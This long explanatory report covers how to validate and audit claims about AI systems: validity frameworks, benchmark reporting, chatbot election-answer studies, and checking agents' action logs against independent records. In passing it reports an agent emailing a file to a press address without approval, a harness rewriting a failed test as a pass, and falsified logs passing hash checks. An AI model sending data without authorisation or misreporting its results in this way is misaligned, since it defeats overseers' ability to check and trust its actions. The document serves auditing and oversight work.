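Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution prepare a "Validity Case" for each claim behind a consequential decision, explaining the evidence, the assumptions and the uses they justify. The proposal also covers claims that a company makes only through its interface or practices, as when it labels a retention score "diligence" on a screen. The institution must answer seven questions, which might apply to the hiring model as follows.

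| Question | What the answer would cover |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | A forecast of one-year retention, the jobs and applicants it covers, and its part in the decision |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | How the employer recorded resignations, dismissals and incomplete follow-up, and whose outcomes are missing |
| What could undermine the inference? | Other explanations for departures, such as poor supervision or better offers |
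| Why does the evidence apply here? | Reasons to think that results for past employees hold for current applicants |
| What reliance is justified? | The benefits and harms of the proposed use, compared with alternatives such as a validated work test |
| Who must answer a challenge? | The responsible people, and a reviewer who can disregard the score and correct the decision |
| When must reliance change? | Events that require new validation, such as a new model, and who can suspend use |

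The provider supplies evidence of what the system can do and its known limitations. The deployer, here the employer, must show that this evidence applies to its own applicants and justify the decision policy it actually uses. A designated assessor then examines whether the evidence supports the proposed use. Mukundan and colleagues want the assessor to be independent if the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or the institution has an incentive to skew the review.

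The assessor can reach four findings:

- The claim has no defensible meaning. The institution must reformulate or withdraw it before relying on it.
- The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient. The institution must find more evidence, narrow the use or hold off.
- The evidence supports a bounded use. The institution may rely on the system for that use only, with monitoring and enforceable restrictions, and only if the law allows it.
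- The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails. The institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

In the hiring case, the employer would have to remove the claim about diligence from its guidance to managers and from the reasons it gives applicants. It could not reject anyone automatically until it had evidence about the applicants and the policy. It could propose a narrower use, but would have to evaluate that separately.

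Nobody has yet shown that the Validity Case works. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs empirical testing, including of whether assessors reach consistent findings, and that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. Without a competent assessor who is free to reject the claim, the Validity Case could easily become just another document.

A related exercise suggests that consistency will be hard to achieve. *Measurement to meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework that also judges evidence by the claim it has to support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applies that framework to 19 studies of whether AI agents have properties that could make them hard to control. Three of the paper's authors independently rated each study's construct validity, external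 validity and content validity (how fully a test covers the property in question), and settled differences by majority vote.

None of the 19 studies had high external validity, mostly because they used artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues therefore rated loss of control only "weakly plausible", which describes the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. More studies in similar settings would not solve this problem. The ratings also depended on how strict the raters were. Situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring of the same studies would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible".

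### From a concept to a score

Some of these disagreements start before anyone runs a test, because people use the same word for different things. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) borrows a scheme from political science that separates four levels of measurement, and illustrates it with the example of measuring how often a system produces demeaning text.

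1. The background concept is everything people might mean by "demeaning".
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as a list of patterns that includes comparing a social group to animals or to a disease.
3. The measurement instrument is the means of applying the definition, such as a classifier trained to recognise those patterns.
4. The instance-level measurements are the results, such as a yes or no for each output.

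Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a measurement instrument without first defining the concept precisely. Crowdworkers for two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, had to interpret a broad definition themselves, and their interpretations may have conflicted. Writing down a precise definition lets people outside the field debate whether it is the right one, separately from the more technical question of whether a classifier applies it correctly.

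*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) says that evaluators also have to define the amount they are measuring, the instances they examine and the population those instances come from. Suppose a company wants to know how often its search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use. If it samples outputs from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, it will probably overestimate the rate by a wide margin, even if it labels every output correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers what evaluators should specify, but not how to carry out the measurement or what to decide based on it.

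### What a performance claim needs

Before anyone can check a claim that a system performs well, the company has to supply six things.

- The exact version and configuration. This includes the model, its instructions and tools, any safeguards, and the interface through which the evaluators reached it.
- The test data and their origin. An auditor needs to know who chose the cases, which population they represent, and whether the developers used any of them in training.
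- The scoring rule. The company must state what counts as correct, who or what decides, and how it treats partial answers and refusals.
- A trivial baseline, which is the score of a method that requires no skill, such as flagging everyone or doing nothing.
- Results for each source of data, since an average can hide a source on which the system fails.
- The uncertainty, at least from the limited number of cases.

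Companies seldom provide all of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the published results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the settings for generating answers. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported a result, outsiders had supplied the details in 16.6 percent of cases and developers in none.

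The missing details can matter a great deal. Reuel and colleagues also compared groups of results reported by more than one organisation, and in about half of the groups the scores differed by more than 5 percent. Even a benchmark's name can be ambiguous. The researchers traced a reported score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to one part of a specific version, MATH-500.

The baseline matters because a test can be easier to pass than it looks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an earlier study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark. An agent that scored 45 percent on such a test would have shown very little. The paper also reports that success rates on a shopping benchmark varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which software played the customer. The description of a test should therefore include the evaluator's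 set-up.

### Checking a claim of 98 percent accuracy

A vendor claims that its assistant answers 98 percent of parents' questions about school admissions correctly. An auditor draws 200 questions at random from those that parents asked last month and finds 188 correct answers, or 94 percent. The sample might be unrepresentative by chance, so the auditor next works out which accuracy rates are reasonably compatible with the result.

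The Wilson interval is a standard method for this. With p as the observed share, n as the number of cases and z as 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.94 and n = 200, this gives 0.932 ± 0.034, or about 90 to 96.5 percent. Since 98 percent lies outside the interval, the claim fails for the questions parents asked last month. The vendor may still have measured 98 percent on its own test set, if that set had easier questions or the vendor scored answers more leniently, but it would then have to restrict its claim to that set.

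A smaller sample might not have settled whether the claim was true. If the auditor had checked 40 questions and found 38 correct, the interval would run from about 83 to 99 percent, which is compatible with the claim but also with a much less accurate assistant.

A vendor that tests a system on 200 questions can show that its accuracy is at least 98 percent only if every answer is correct. With 198 correct answers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 96.4 to 99.7 percent, so the true rate could still be below 98. With all 200 correct, the lower end of the interval is just above 98 percent. A vendor that wants to allow for a few errors needs a larger sample or a more modest claim.

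The calculation also assumes that the 200 questions are independent. If the auditor had taken 20 questions and reworded each one ten times, the interval would be too narrow. The calculation doesn't allow for mistakes in marking either, so a badly marked test can still have a narrow interval. Caban offers a rough heuristic for combining different losses of validity, which multiplies the shares that remain after each loss. A test that loses 30 percent of its validity through badly chosen tasks, 20 percent through unrealistic simulation and 25 percent through poor judging retains 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42 percent. These percentages are hard to measure in practice.

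### One score for six sources

The benchmark *CatchBench* (2026) includes a test of whether software can spot AI agents with more permissions than their tasks require. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran it with a detector that combines five rules citing guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation. They also created the benchmark, so this was not an independent check. The detector's pooled F1 score was 0.654.

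| Source | How the source got its labels | Flag everything | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | A language model judged | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | A language model judged | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP | A language model judged | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent | Relabelling of a roster | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent | Permissions declared minus permissions used | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic | Artificially added permissions | 0.763 | 0.842 |
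| Pooled | All four methods | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The pooled score doesn't show that the individual scores range from 0.411 to 0.961. The detector beats a rule that flags everything by the widest margin, 0.257, on n8n, even though its score is lowest there. A buyer who looked only at the scores might conclude that it works worst on n8n. On MCP and SWE-agent, it does slightly worse than flagging everything.

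The baseline varies so much because true cases are much more common in some sources than in others. A rule that flags everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of true cases, s. Its F1 score is therefore 2s / (1 + s), which is 0.154 if about 8 percent of cases are true and 0.763 if about 62 percent are.

The detector's best score, 0.961 on InjecAgent, is also its least informative, because a rule that uses only the order of declarations in a configuration scores a perfect 1.000 there. The detector's score may reflect how InjecAgent's creators assembled the data rather than an ability to spot excessive permissions.

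The rerun reproduced the earlier output byte for byte, which confirms the calculation but not that the labels are right or that the detector would work on a new company's agents. The intervals CatchBench reports are also calculated as if the labels were correct, so they do not cover errors by the language model that judged three of the sources.

### Chatbots' answers about voting

A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows how much a test result can depend on the configuration and the scoring rule. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports on seven chatbots and AI search tools. The nonprofit's researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions verbatim as questions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated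 fact. That average is a poor guide to any one product, since the rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Anthropic questioned whether the test represented what voters see, as McQue (2026) reported in a story for the American broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a company spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through an API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable.

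Anthropic's objection about external validity is fair, since voters mostly use the app. It is a reason to check the app, but not evidence that the app made fewer mistakes. The nonprofit's comparison is the right kind of evidence, and would be stronger if outsiders could see the paired answers. A result from early October may also not describe the app that voters used in November. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, published on 14 October 2026, describes continued work on its election safeguards, and the spokesperson said the company had recently updated Claude's default instructions in the app.

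The rate also depends on what counts as a bad answer. *Innovating for the Public Good* judged that 5.9 percent of the voting answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. That is less than half the share with any wrong or outdated fact. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a different study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers sets a stricter standard, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict. A chatbot that answers less often could also look more accurate while helping fewer people. The chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

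Anthropic has also drawn a conclusion that went beyond what its test measured. In an earlier update on its election safeguards, it reported that two of its models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of test questions about the midterms. It concluded that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information". The figures show how often the models searched. To support a claim about accuracy, Anthropic would also need to check the answers, because a search can return last year's deadline or the model can misread the page.

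### The cost of full validation

Few organisations could afford a Validity Case for every claim they make. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, each with its own users and ways to fail. For open-ended conversations, Mukundan and colleagues themselves doubt that a benchmark average can serve as a guarantee, because nobody can predict what people will type. Strict demands could also keep a useful system out of a school or clinic while staff go on using their own judgment, which nobody has validated either. Mukundan and colleagues want equivalent scrutiny of human procedures, which is consistent but adds to the cost.

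The evidence should match the claim and what happens if the claim is wrong. Suppose a vendor sells schools an AI assistant that answers parents' questions about admissions. To claim that one version answered 188 of 200 randomly chosen questions correctly last month, the vendor needs only the questions, the answers and the scoring rule. To claim that it will do as well next year, the vendor also needs evidence that the questions and the admission rules will stay much the same. A school that wants the assistant to advise parents without staff checking the answers needs to know which errors it makes and whether parents would notice them in time. A provider can share one set of general test results with many customers, but each customer still has to show that the results apply to its own case.

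This reply is convincing for modest uses, and it gives companies a reason to claim less. But it holds only if they use the system as narrowly as they describe it. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a restriction may have little effect if it appears only in technical documentation, and they want it built into interfaces and staff procedures. If an employer validates a retention forecast but lets managers keep reading it as a measure of diligence, the employer is still acting on the broader claim without having validated it.

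## Fixing a claim and its records before the check

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching files or sending emails. Companies make claims about what their agents do as well as how accurate they are. A firm might tell its clients that a person approves every external email its agent sends. A test score can't verify that claim because the claim is about particular emails. People can check it only if the firm's systems recorded the necessary information when the emails were sent.

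Zhao and colleagues argue that an auditor can check a claim like this only if someone has settled four things before anyone reads the evidence:

1. The policy and its version.
2. The actions and the period that the claim covers.
3. The records that would settle the claim, and who writes each one. The auditor must be able to obtain them.
4. The decision rule, which sets out what findings would confirm or refute the claim.

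They adapted this from the conditions accountants set for accepting an assurance engagement. Here the policy serves as the criteria, and the actions and period are the subject matter. The claim "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet these conditions because it includes no policy, period or record.

Settling these points in advance matters because a firm can reinterpret a vague claim to fit almost any unfavorable evidence. Suppose a client learns that the agent emailed a document to a journalist. The firm could reply that an employee clicked "OK" in a chat window, that the claim was only about client files, or that the approval policy came into force a week later. Each reading may be reasonable, but the firm would choose one already knowing which would clear it.

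There is also a practical reason, since nobody can add a missing field to last month's log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proves that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can tell from the records whether an action complied, no matter how many events they include. For example, if an email log omits recipients, nobody can tell from it whether a rule about recipients was followed. A firm that writes out its claim in February can still add any missing fields to the log before March.

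### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

For a claim that every action of some kind complied with a policy, Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts.

The records contradict the claim if they show that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. If the violation is an omission, such as an approval that nobody gave, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, someone may have given the approval and the system may have lost the entry.

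The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records include every action within its scope (coverage) and each of those actions complied.

In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One unapproved email refutes "a person approves every external email", even if the auditor never sees the other 5,000. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for every email, including any missing from the agent's own log.

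### One claim and five sets of records

Zhao and colleagues work through the claim about emails with records invented for teaching. A firm's agent can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. Three systems keep records. The agent writes its own log. An authorization server, which another team runs, issues permissions called grants and logs each one. All external email passes through a mail gateway, which logs deliveries and calculates a hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file changes) of every attachment.

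The firm's policy, P-7, requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. The restated claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the firm's original statement because it would not cover a confidential paragraph pasted into an email with no attachment.

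Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration (State A), which allows the agent to email any address and includes an approval step. The auditor learns what the agent could do, and that its permissions are broader than its task requires, since the task involves only one outside lawyer. But the configuration contains no emails, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true.

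For tx-19, an email sent on 4 March, all three records agree (State B). The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that user Alvarez had approved a grant for that recipient and attachment. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and a matching hash. The auditor could therefore confirm that this email met the policy without relying on the agent's account, but would still have to match every other delivery in March before supporting the claim.

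Two days later the agent sent an attachment to a press address (tx-23, State C). The agent's log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in its chat window but no grant, and the gateway logged the delivery. The authorization server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. This absence contradicts the claim, whatever happened to the other emails. The records do not show whether Alvarez meant to send the document.

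For tx-31, the agent's log contains no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the entry to other systems' records (State D). The firm also lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Someone may have approved the email, so the auditor reports the verdict as undecidable, not as a violation, and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. The loss could matter for other emails too. If someone could have issued a grant for tx-23 during the missing hour, the server's log would not have been complete for the relevant period, and the auditor could not have called tx-23 a violation.

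Finally, the agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account (State E). The agent's log has a valid signature and a valid hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later change to one entry would break the chain. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for this email, but the claim covers only emails that the agent sent. The verdict is undecidable until another record identifies the sender. The gateway could have provided that record by logging the program that sent each email.

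### Two worlds with the same log

An auditor with only the agent's log cannot confirm the claim, even if every entry is in order. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories.

1. The agent's log lists two emails, a and b, each with a valid grant.
2. In one possible world, these are the only emails the agent sent, so the claim holds.
3. In another, the agent also sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log, so the claim fails.
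4. The log is identical in both worlds, so a rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with email c, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world without it. A sound rule is one that never gives either verdict wrongly, so it must return "undecidable".

The employer with incomplete information about its staff faced a similar problem, because its records fitted both careless employees and employees with better offers. More entries in the agent's log would not help the auditor, who needs a record that would differ between the two cases. The gateway's log is such a record because it contains c only if the agent sent it. If the authorization server's log is complete and has no grant for c, it contradicts the claim.

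The gateway's log can help support the claim only if every external email has to pass through the gateway. If the agent can also send files through a web form, the auditor could see the same records whether the claim is true or false.

### What agents add to ordinary auditing

Accountants have long tested records for omissions. The auditing standard *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded transactions really happened, from completeness, meaning that the records include every transaction they should. The accountants' body ACCA teaches students to test the two in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor picks sales from the ledger and looks for the orders and dispatch notes behind them. To test completeness, the auditor picks customer orders and looks for the matching sales in the ledger, because starting from the ledger would never reveal a sale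 missing from it.

Both tests need something to compare the ledger with. A company's customers and bank have their own records of its sales, but an agent's actions may leave no trace outside the agent's own log. Zhao and colleagues therefore set three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent's actions: an independent record must cover the actions, authorization must be tied to the details of each action, and completeness must be checked separately from integrity.

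#### Coverage

Showing coverage requires evidence that rules out unrecorded violations. One way to get this evidence is to have another system, such as the mail gateway, also record every action.

Few agents seem to have such a record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness, the software that runs the agent. Records can have gaps even when no one is dishonest. The harness of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made but looked complete. Other agents did much better. Of 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would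 have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

Dai and colleagues then kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded the traffic between harness and model, the processes that ran, and the files that changed. They checked each log against the other using rules they had fixed before the runs, and caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading was less reliable in an earlier set of 115 altered records, where panels of three people noticed 37 percent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the originals.

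The second log also has to be recorded in the right place. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the log of model traffic contained the same falsehood as the harness's record. The log of processes still had the real result, and it exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a software test had failed. This supports using a mail gateway in the email case, because the gateway records what left the firm rather than what the agent reported. But the tasks in *Hearsay* lasted at most seven minutes, and an agent that works for days across several companies' systems may be much harder to cover.

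#### Authorization

The evidence must also show that a person approved the details of the action, which under P-7 are the recipient and the attachment. A click in the agent's chat window is weak evidence of approval because the agent writes the record of the click.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for agents' permissions, makes the same distinction. Under this draft, confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the agent must tie them to a grant from the authorization server. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a version called AIMS.

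Zhao and colleagues point out that the draft's minimum list of fields for an audit log includes the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A firm could therefore keep every required field and still be unable to show that someone had approved sending a specific file to a specific person.

People who must approve hundreds of emails one at a time may stop reading the requests. Zhao and colleagues respond that a person can approve a defined batch, such as four documents for one lawyer, and that an auditor can still check each email against that approval.

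#### Integrity and completeness

Integrity means that recorded entries have not changed since the system wrote them. Companies often offer logs with signatures and hash chains as audit trails. Signatures and hash chains help protect integrity, but not completeness. Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own log as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in 14 others. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries afterwards.

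*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) explains that a chain also verifies after losing its newest entries, because the remaining links are intact. The paper adds that completeness is hardest to maintain when a system is under stress, and several published designs let an agent continue when logging fails. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

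A log is harder to rewrite later if an outside party receives regular checkpoints of it. But if the agent never logged email c, the checkpoints will not include that email either.

### Six common claims about agents

Zhao and colleagues apply their method to six claims that companies often make about agents.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Identifiers in the run records for the model, its tools and controls such as the approval step, matching the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
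| Every external action is logged | Each action and its details, matched in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| A person approves every external transmission | A grant that a user approved, covering each action and its details and valid at the time | What the approver understood; who is legally responsible |
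| The agent follows policy P | The version of the policy in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and hash chain, checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; a comparison with a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
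| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The exact versions tested, results for each data source against a trivial baseline, and a repeat run | Whether the result carries over to a new setting |

The last column is useful to a buyer because sales material often implies more than the evidence can establish. "A person approves every transmission" suggests that someone read the email and thought about it. The grant shows only that someone signed in as Alvarez and approved it. The firm could learn how attentive its approvers generally are by occasionally submitting requests that a careful approver should refuse and counting the refusals, but this would not show what Alvarez understood on 4 March.

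None of the six claims is about outcomes. The three verdicts suit rules that each action either follows or breaks, so they don't fit a claim like "the agent saves our clients money". Fixing the period and the measure of cost in advance would still help, but a log of the agent's actions doesn't include what clients would have paid without the agent.

### How much one exception should count

Auditors do not always treat a single exception as decisive. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the auditor considers how widespread the deficiencies are and what rate of deviations is tolerable. The audit firm Schellman notes that an exception does not necessarily lead to a qualified opinion, meaning one with reservations. A company with one unapproved email in 10,000 might therefore still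 receive a clean report.

The two approaches check different claims, so the stricter rule can still be correct. An approval system can work well and still fail once, but one failure makes a claim about "every" email false. The firm could instead claim that a person approved at least 99.9 percent of external emails. The decision rule would then have to cover emails with missing records. If 3 of 10,000 emails broke the policy and 20 are undecidable, there were between 3 and 23 violations, and the claim is also undecidable because it allows up to 10.

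The rule for supporting a claim is also stricter than ordinary practice. The two-worlds argument proves that the agent's log cannot rule out a hidden violation, but other facts may make one unlikely, such as the log having matched the gateway's in every earlier check. Accountants who give reasonable assurance accept a low risk of being wrong. Zhao and colleagues leave out sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter to the report's readers), so an auditor has to decide separately how much risk to accept.

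### Untested parts of the method

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their case measures nothing and that they have not tested their method. To test it, they suggest planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting some fields or whole records and re-signing a shortened log. The researchers would count correct verdicts and false findings of contradiction, and time each check. *Hearsay* already provides good evidence that a second record exposes omissions. It doesn't show whether two auditors would restate a company's claim the same way, or how often companies could supply the records.

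The proofs also assume that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of the records but never invent any. If they could invent actions, an incomplete log would still not be enough to verify a claim, because even more possible worlds would fit the same records. Invented actions could undermine a contradiction, which depends on the violation being real, though a firm has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

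It is riskier to assume that the gateway and the authorization server are independent and accurate. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run them, so senior managers might be able to alter all three records. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing and content. He also points out that a false record can pass every automatic check of its form. A copy held outside the firm offers better protection. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and the copies matched the second log exactly.

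### Rules about meaning, and the cost to privacy

Logs are least useful for claims about what a message means. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to structural rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval", because a machine can check them from recorded fields. They list rules like "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an open problem. The hash in the gateway's log can show that the agent sent the file Alvarez approved, but not whether the file identified a customer.

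A firm could replace such a rule with a structural one, for example by requiring the agent to run every attachment through redaction software before sending it. An auditor could check this from the records, but the software might miss some names. To find out how often it misses them, someone would have to read a sample of the attachments and report an error rate, as with the assistant that answered parents' questions about admissions. An auditor can therefore test a claim about meaning, but usually as a performance claim with a margin of error.

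Reading the attachments would also expose the information the rule is supposed to protect. Even without the attachments, a log of every email is a record of the firm's clients and staff. Zhao and colleagues don't analyze privacy, but they do recommend that the second record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. In the email case, the gateway can log an attachment's hash without keeping the file.

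Nian and colleagues reply more directly to the objection that auditing agents costs too much or is too invasive. They recommend selective recording, redaction and encryption, and report that checking and recording each action before it happens added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. This figure comes from their own tool and excludes storage, which can be substantial. In one set of runs, the second log that Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check, although 1.08 times would have been enough. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to reconcile detailed audit records with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose.

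## Grading evidence by how far the company must be trusted

In the email case, the same firm owned the agent, the mail gateway and the authorization server. A client who accepted the gateway and server logs would still be trusting the firm, though less than a client who accepted the agent's own log. Some researchers treat how far the firm must be trusted as the main question about any piece of audit evidence. In their view, the same document can be strong or weak evidence, depending on who produced it and what the auditor could see.

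Probabilities make the argument clearer. Suppose an AI company publishes a report stating that its model refused 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks. The effect on a reader's confidence should depend on the ratio

P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

Suppose a company would publish a report supporting its claim with a probability of 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, because it might choose easy requests or leave out bad runs. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so a reader who began with even odds should now think the claim 60 percent likely. If an outside auditor chose the requests and saw every run, the probability of the auditor signing the same report might still be 0.9 if the claim were true but only 0.05 if it were false. The ratio would then be 18, and the reader's confidence should rise to about 95 percent, even if the two reports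 were identical. Adding detail to the company's version would help little, because the added detail could be misleading too.

A company has little reason to invent evidence against itself, so an unfavourable document can be convincing even if no outsider has checked it. For example, Moodle's own screenshots were enough to refute its promise about labelling AI. An auditor needs independent evidence mainly for claims that the company wants people to believe.

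### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting what the company says.

- **AAL-1:** The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system.
- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
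- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks.
- **AAL-4:** The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

Non-public information could include a model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. This information matters because a company may use a model internally for months without releasing it, and tests of its public products would miss any risks from that model.

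In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for developers of the most capable models. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so nobody could offer an audit that ruled out deception. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

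The level describes the audit, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit can find serious problems, and a company with only an AAL-1 audit may be safe.

An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies change their models and the surrounding software, and people start using them differently. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors of the email agent could state that every external email passes through the gateway. If the firm later let the agent upload files through a web form, the finding would expire, even if nobody had discovered a violation.

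The list of assumptions has to separate changes that could affect the claim from those that could not, because if every software update cancelled the audit, a company that updates its product weekly would never have a valid one. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, hold extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor whatever changes quickly, such as how a model responds through its API.

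### Who could have altered a record

The AALs grade a whole audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) also grades the individual records that an auditor uses to audit an AI agent, based on who could have falsified each record without anyone noticing.

| Grade | Type of record | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account, such as a message that Alvarez approved an email | The agent |
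| 1 | A log under the provider's control that the agent cannot alter | The provider, or whoever hosts the system |
| 2 | Log entries with a combined hash that an outside party holds | Anyone who can make a false entry before the outside party receives the hash |
| 3 | A record made inside attested hardware | Anyone who has compromised the hardware |

Attested hardware has a protected area that signs a statement identifying the program that ran there. An outsider can use the statement to check that a record came from that program rather than from someone typing in a false entry. Even grade 3 requires some trust, because Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that nobody has compromised the hardware and that the parties are not secretly colluding.

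These grades don't depend on how much access the auditor has. An auditor might see a model's internal workings and every log the company holds, yet have only grade 1 evidence because the company could have altered the files first. More access gives the auditor more chances to notice inconsistencies, but it doesn't make a file harder to falsify.

A record with a high grade can still be incomplete. If software stops reading a long web page partway through, it can calculate a correct hash of the part it read, and attested hardware can sign that hash. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification provider that observed 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because the readings might have been partial. Seventy-four of those readings ended at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the provider's instrument would read. Nobody had tampered with these records, but they could have misled a reader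 who took them for whole pages.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include a note on whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it excludes and why. Without the note, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record contains. In the email case, the note on the authorization server's log would mention the hour the firm lost while moving its storage.

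Two more scales from 0 to 3 measure the auditor's independence. One concerns who controls the auditor. Self-review gets 0, another team in the same reporting line gets 1, and an outside organisation that the audited party pays gets 2. To get 3, the auditor must have enforceable access rights, and someone other than the audited party must appoint and pay it.

The other scale concerns whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the audited system, such as the underlying model. Shared components tend to cause shared mistakes. If two systems each miss a share p of all faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

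P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

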